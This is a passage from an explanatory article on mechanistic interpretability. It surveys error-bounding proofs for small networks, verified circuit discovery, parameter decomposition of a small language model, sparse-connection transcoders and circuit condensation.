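Here a and b are the inputs and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The approximation error depends on how far apart the phases are and how steep the curve is. If m neurons have evenly spaced phases and the slope is at most 2, the error is at most 2π²/m. Doubling the number of neurons halves this bound, whereas adding terms to a sum without structure makes its worst case larger.

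The program calculates this bound from the weights without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The guaranteed error was smaller than the typical value of the integral, so the bound was not vacuous. Some structureless error remains because the neurons' inputs aren't perfect waves. For most neurons, the main frequency explains over 96% of the variation in the input.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations of networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two ways, but Wu and colleagues couldn't derive a useful accuracy bound from either. They proposed a more complete explanation and used it to construct an idealised version of each network. Their program calculates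 how far the right answer scores above any other in the idealised network, then checks whether the real network could differ by enough to change the answer.

This took about a third of the time needed to check every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The lower guarantees for the rest don't show that the explanation is wrong for them, since a loose bound on the difference would also lower the guarantee.

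### Interactions between crosscoder features

These proofs all required researchers to work out a network's algorithm by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could construct a proof from a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features that reconstructs the activations of many layers. The proof bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer:

```
error after a layer  ≤  K · (error after the previous layer)  +  new error
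```

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 10 for every layer and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound on the total error after four layers is 111.1.

Some of the new error arises because several features feed into the same neuron. The simplest version of the proof considers only the feature that contributes most to a neuron on a given token (the dominant feature) and counts all the others as error. The error from each of the others is proportional to:

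```
|feature's activation · its virtual weight into the neuron| · size of the neuron's output weights
```

This limit adds up weak contributions as if they never cancelled. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the dominant feature on average supplied only 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron.

The researchers then trained new crosscoders on the same model, with a penalty on the average contribution of all non-dominant features. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised it to 92% but increased reconstruction error by 25%.

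They also tested what happened in the model's second layer when they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron. The standard crosscoder retained 10% of the performance it had with all its features, while one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. The language model was the same in both cases, so how diffuse its computation looks depends partly on the features researchers use to describe it. (The dominant feature can differ for every neuron and token, so this doesn't mean that one feature did most of the layer's work.)

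The method gives useful bounds for single MLP layers, but its bounds for the whole model are still vacuous, partly because of errors in the crosscoders' reconstructions. Even with all features kept, replacing the first layer's activations with their reconstruction preserved over 90% of that layer's benefit to the model's loss, but doing the same in the last layer preserved only 13%.

### Circuits with guarantees

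Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, built guarantees into the search for circuits. Like ACDC, their algorithm tries to remove one component at a time. But it removes a component only if a separate program, called a verifier, can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the full network. To test this, Hadad and colleagues connect the circuit and the full network side by side, and the verifier calculates how far apart their outputs could be. They offer two kinds of guarantee:

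- **Input robustness.** The circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in a small region around some chosen images. Everything outside the circuit is zero.
- **Patching robustness.** On the chosen images, the circuit's output stays within the tolerance when its complement has the activations produced by any input in such a region.

The second guarantee limits the combined effect of everything the circuit leaves out, at least for activations from that region. The tolerance also applies to the total difference from the full network, whereas ACDC's threshold limits only the increase from each removal.

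Hadad and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary search that tests the circuit only on the chosen images. The table shows the results for input robustness:

| Task | Components in the network | Average size, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average size, guaranteed circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
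| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |

Most ordinary circuits stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the images, and adding a few components prevented this. But the networks are far smaller than language models. The digit classifier has 10,479 parameters, and finding one guaranteed circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, depending on the task.

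The guarantees are also narrow. Each covers small regions around three images of the same kind. When Hadad and colleagues allowed the digits' pixels to change five times as much, the guaranteed circuits grew to an average of 29 of the 31 neurons. The tolerance is fairly large too. For digits and photographs, the right answer's logit could differ by up to 2, which can change its odds against another answer by a factor of 7. The omitted components may therefore still have a substantial joint effect.

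Hadad and colleagues also proved that a stricter guarantee rules out unnecessary groups of components. Normally, a circuit can contain two components that cancel each other out, so that removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both doesn't. This can't happen if the circuit stays within the tolerance for every combination of activations that its complement could have, including those that occur on the inputs in question. Adding a component then only fixes its activation at a value the proof already allowed for, so a larger circuit is always valid if a smaller one is. Therefore, if a group could be removed, any one of its members could also be removed alone.

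### Estimates that assume independence

Because worst-case bounds grow so quickly, Gross and colleagues suggest trying typical-case estimates instead. They cite *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which studies estimates that treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the product of four remainders in the matrix example, such an estimate would be about 0.1 instead of 100. It comes from reasoning about the weights, without running the network on samples. But it isn't a proof, because a new argument can change it.

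Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any general method can accept the sound arguments of this kind and reject the spurious ones. Someone might make a spurious argument, for example, by pointing out only the correlations that make a network look safe.

Assuming independence ignores the weak correlations that make small contributions add up. In the earlier example of 10,000 weak inputs, a correlation of 0.001 would make the estimate too low by a factor of more than three.

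In a small test, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders, which looked like normally distributed noise, with random numbers from the same distribution. The largest difference within a row of the product then averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders did have some structure. The errors were larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that training left these larger errors in place because a large maximum usually exceeds the next-largest number by more, so a little noise does less harm.

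Assuming independence would have underestimated the error here by about 30%. That is much closer than the worst-case bounds, which overestimated it by factors of 3 to 1,500. But in a safety guarantee, underestimating the error is more dangerous than overestimating it, and correlations this slight could matter far more in a larger network, where the sums are longer.

Running the network on a few hundred inputs and measuring how much the whole sum varies would capture the effect of every correlation at once. The result can correct the estimate, but only for the kinds of input in the sample.

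## Reducing the number of connections that matter

Measurements and bounds apply to a network's existing connections. Some researchers instead look for a description of the same network in which fewer connections matter, or train the network further until fewer do.

### One strong connection that looks like 10,000 weak ones

Suppose 100 units each connect to 100 others, and all 10,000 weights are 0.01. Every connection looks negligible. But all the receiving units compute the same number, 0.01 times the sum of the inputs, so the whole matrix does only one thing. We can write it as a column times a row:

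```
W  =  u vᵀ      where u and v each have 100 entries of 0.1

each entry of W  =  0.1 · 0.1  =  0.01
```

Both vectors have length 1, and the matrix has rank one. If we measure the inputs along v and 99 directions perpendicular to v, and the outputs along u and 99 directions perpendicular to u, the matrix has a single weight of 1 and 9,999 zeros. The network computes exactly what it did before.

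Flipping the signs of some entries of u and v makes the structure harder to see, because the weights become a mix of 0.01 and −0.01 that looks like noise. But if all 10,000 signs are actually random, the strongest connection between any two directions has a weight of only about 0.2, and it takes the 18 strongest to account for half of the total squared weight. So a change of units can reveal existing structure in weak connections, but it can't create structure from noise.

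Changing units is free only where a network just adds and multiplies. That is true of the residual stream but not of neurons, because each neuron applies its activation function to its own total. There may also be more natural units than dimensions. The triangle of three features in two dimensions splits into three rank-one matrices:

```
1.0  −0.50  −0.50      1  0  0      0  −0.50  0      0  0  −0.50
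0.0   0.87  −0.87   =  0  0  0   +  0   0.87  0   +  0  0  −0.87
```

Each matrix on the right reads one feature and writes its direction, so when only one feature is active, only its matrix contributes to the output. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to find directions like u and v, would return at most two parts here, because the matrix has only two rows. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that can find all three.

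### Splitting the weights into components

Attribution-based parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components, each with as many entries as the original. Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions. They should add up to the original weights, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each should have low rank. To decide which components an input needs, the researchers used gradients to estimate each one's effect on the output and kept those with the largest effects.

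The researchers tested this on a toy network with 40 features in 10 dimensions. Each feature got its own component, which pointed in almost exactly the right direction but was about 6.5% too small. The components still added up to the original weights, so the missing part must have ended up in other features' components. The researchers suspect interference between features caused this. With five features in two dimensions, the components were 11% too small and training was brittle.

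They also split the network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and found a component for each function. Ablating half of the components that an input didn't need usually changed the output only slightly, though some components also helped compute a second function. They decomposed only the neurons' weights, so the result doesn't apply to the mixing matrix that later turned out to explain the network's apparent advantage.

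The main obstacle to scaling to larger models was memory, since every component takes as much as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, each subcomponent requires storing 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The method trains an auxiliary network to predict how important each subcomponent is on each input. It multiplies the unimportant ones by random factors between zero and one, and penalises any change in the output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to a toy transformer and one layer of GPT-2 small.

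Random strengths were too weak a test for whole language models. Braun and colleagues (2026) found that an adversary could make the output worse than chance by choosing the strengths of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore includes such an adversary in training.

### Ten thousand parts of a language model

Braun and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their training objective has five terms:

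```
loss  =  ½ · D(adversarial masks)  +  ½ · D(random masks)
         +  a · average over tokens of  Σ gᵖ
         +  b · average over tokens of  Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + G)
         +  c · average of Δ²
```

D is the KL divergence of the masked model's output from the original model's, with the masks weakening each subcomponent as far as its importance g allows. The researchers set the constants a, b and c.

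The second line penalises using many subcomponents on one token. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The third line discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. G is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over a batch of text. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on 2,000 tokens is about 10% larger than the combined penalty for two subcomponents that are each important on 1,000 tokens, so training can lower the penalty by splitting it.

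The last line covers Δ, the difference between a matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. This difference could contain any number of weak connections. Braun and colleagues always give Δ an importance of zero, so both kinds of mask can weaken it or switch it off, and training penalises any effect this has on the output. This error term can therefore contain an important computation only if the masks fail to detect it.

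The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 matrices, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. That is about nine per matrix, compared with up to 768 independent directions in each original matrix.

| What runs | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
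| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss. This share falls quickly because most of the improvement in a model's loss comes early in training.

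Removing Δ raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, so the unassigned weight has very little effect on ordinary text. Switching off the subcomponents that the auxiliary network marks as unimportant, about 9,770 at each token, raises the loss by another 0.22 nats, which typically makes the right token 20% less probable. This increase could come from a few misjudged subcomponents or from small contributions by thousands of them. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that importance is a matter of degree. They suggest replacing the nearly yes-or-no scores with a scale that would let researchers choose between a short description and an accurate one.

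The decomposition also fails when an adversary can adjust the masks enough times. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 adjustments and 25 nats after 160, while setting all 24 matrices to zero gives only 67. As we saw earlier, an adversary can line up harmless noise, but this one had to use the same masks for 128 passages, which makes noise a less likely explanation. Braun and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, but they suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

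### Six parts or 150

The adversary makes a large difference to what a circuit explanation contains. Given "The princess lost", the model continues with "her" with a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction, once with adversarial and random masks and once with neither. The search without them found six subcomponents, and the other found 150:

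| Subcomponents outside the circuit | Probability of "her" with 6 | Probability of "her" with 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| At random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| At adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six connections are easy to interpret. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" by making pronouns such as "her" more likely. They also work for "The lady lost". But they don't suppress pathways that favour other words, so the adversary can defeat them. The circuit of 150 is much more robust, though its drop to 0.443 suggests it is still missing something.

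Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the small number of subcomponents as evidence that a model's weights are not impenetrably complex. The decomposition finds structure in weak connections, since a single subcomponent can combine thousands of small weights that work together. However, we can't infer from the number of subcomponents how many interactions between them matter. Braun and colleagues estimated these interactions from gradients on one prompt at a time, and they point out that nobody could compute the model's output from the resulting graphs. They also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

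Editing provides some evidence that the parts are real. When the researchers changed the direction that one subcomponent writes, the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. But conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. The researchers also admit that they picked a favourable case.

Two newer variants appeared in 2026. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* saves computation by looking only for the parts that process a chosen set of data. *Weights Read and Write Features* describes each part by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the tokens on which it is active.

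### Transcoders with few connections

Parameter decomposition reduces the number of parts in use, but each part can still interact with many others. Learned features have the same problem, because each feature of a transcoder typically responds slightly to a long tail of earlier features. Researchers usually prune the connections after training, when they draw an attribution graph. A sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder instead learns which connections to keep while it learns the features:

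```
input to a later feature  =  Σ  M · V · (activation of an earlier feature)
```

V is the virtual weight between the two features, and M is a mask that is either 0 or 1. A penalty on the masks pushes most of them to 0. The masks are the same for every input, so two features are either always or never connected, and nobody has to choose a cut-off afterwards.

The masked transcoder could learn to reproduce the model's activations by a route that the model doesn't use. To discourage this, training also runs the transcoder without masks on the original activations and penalises differences between the two runs.

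This method removes weak connections from the description without explaining them, so whatever they contributed becomes reconstruction error. Attribution graphs add such errors back as error nodes, but the masked transcoder has no error nodes, so its errors pass from layer to layer and grow.

A researcher tried the method on Pythia-70m in an early-stage project. Reconstruction error fell as the transcoder kept more connections, but levelled off above the error of ordinary transcoders, because errors build up even when no connection is masked. Many features also stopped responding to any input during training, a problem that was less severe in ordinary transcoders trained the same way.

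When a typical feature had about 100 connections, many features and connections made sense. One feature, which responds to capitalised words after "of", still had 169 incoming connections. The researcher expected clear benefits only below about 20 connections, and doubted that these results were much more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder. The method also copies attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't simplify the computation of those patterns.

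Memory is another obstacle, because each pair of features in different layers needs its own mask. Suppose a six-layer model has a set of 10,000 features for each attention layer and each MLP. These 12 sets form 66 pairs, each with 100 million masks. The total is 6.6 billion masks, nearly 100 times the number of parameters in Pythia-70m. Storing masks only for features that tend to be active together would take far less memory, but the project had not yet tested this.

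The number of connections also depends on how finely the transcoder divides its features. If it has learned features for "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" but not "animal", a later feature that responds to animals may need hundreds of connections instead of one. Broader features would help, but a model may use both the broad and the specific directions. A transcoder that includes both risks counting the same signal twice.

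### Training a behaviour into fewer edges

Circuit Condensation, which Senthil Kumar introduced in August 2026, changes the model itself. Unlike the weight-sparse transformers trained from scratch at OpenAI, it starts from an existing model and a single behaviour, and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked 30%, replacing their signals with those from a corrupted prompt.
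3. Train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the model is still almost as good at predicting ordinary text. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tested this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original model at similar accuracy. They were 8.1 times smaller on average, about 18 times smaller for indirect object identification, and 2.7 times smaller for completing Python documentation.

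These edges are fairly coarse. All the heads in a layer share their incoming edges, so GPT-2 small has only 2,041 edges, and the count excludes any computation inside a component or in the adapter.

Several controls help to identify what makes the circuits smaller:

| Change to the procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same loop without training the adapter | Circuits 7.4 times larger on average |
| Training the adapter without removing edges | Importance still spread over about as many edges |
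| Removing edges in random order | Circuits typically 50 times larger |
| Removing all the edges in one cut | 2.6% accuracy instead of 96.5%, for circuits of at most 16 edges |
| Replacing each head that feeds the output with another from its layer | 30 of 32 circuits no better than chance |
| Searching for the other three behaviours afterwards | Circuits typically the same size as before |

The reduction therefore depends on combining training with gradual pruning, and it is specific to the chosen behaviour. But condensation didn't eliminate small contributions. When Senthil Kumar removed the remaining edges one at a time, typically only 2.5–15% of the removals lowered accuracy by 5 points or more, depending on the task. No single removal lowered it that much in the largest circuit for Python documentation.

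### The original model or a new one

A condensed circuit could describe a mechanism that the training created rather than one the original model uses. Senthil Kumar reduced this risk by training the adapter to match the original model's probabilities, including its mistakes, rather than the right answers. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of new examples. In 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, they also predicted the original model's errors better than equally small circuits from that model did.

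When Senthil Kumar searched the original model for a circuit at the usual accuracy, the result typically contained every edge of the condensed circuit, so these edges were not new either. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The condensed circuit kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backup heads.

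But matching outputs don't guarantee matching computations, and one experiment suggests that the mechanism did change. Senthil Kumar took pairs of prompts and swapped the signals that indicate which name to avoid. If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, this should flip the answer. Swapping the signals on the same edges flipped it in 93% of pairs in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the original model. In the original model, other edges probably still carried enough of the old information to prevent many of the flips. The condensed circuit fits the explanation better because it no longer has those edges.

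In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit also matched the original model's probabilities more closely, diverging by 0.056 nats, compared with 0.50 for a circuit of similar accuracy from the original model. Training seems to have moved much of what the omitted edges contributed into the ones that remained. This reduces the number of connections that matter but doesn't show what the omitted ones did before training.

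Senthil Kumar therefore says that the circuit describes the adapted model and follows the original closely but not exactly. Someone who wants a model that is easier to inspect could use the adapted one instead, though its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are) is 9% higher on unfamiliar text. When the adapted model runs normally, it still has all the edges outside the circuit. Those edges can still affect its probabilities, although they can't do some of the tasks alone, since removing the circuit typically lowered accuracy to zero on copying and on Python documentation.
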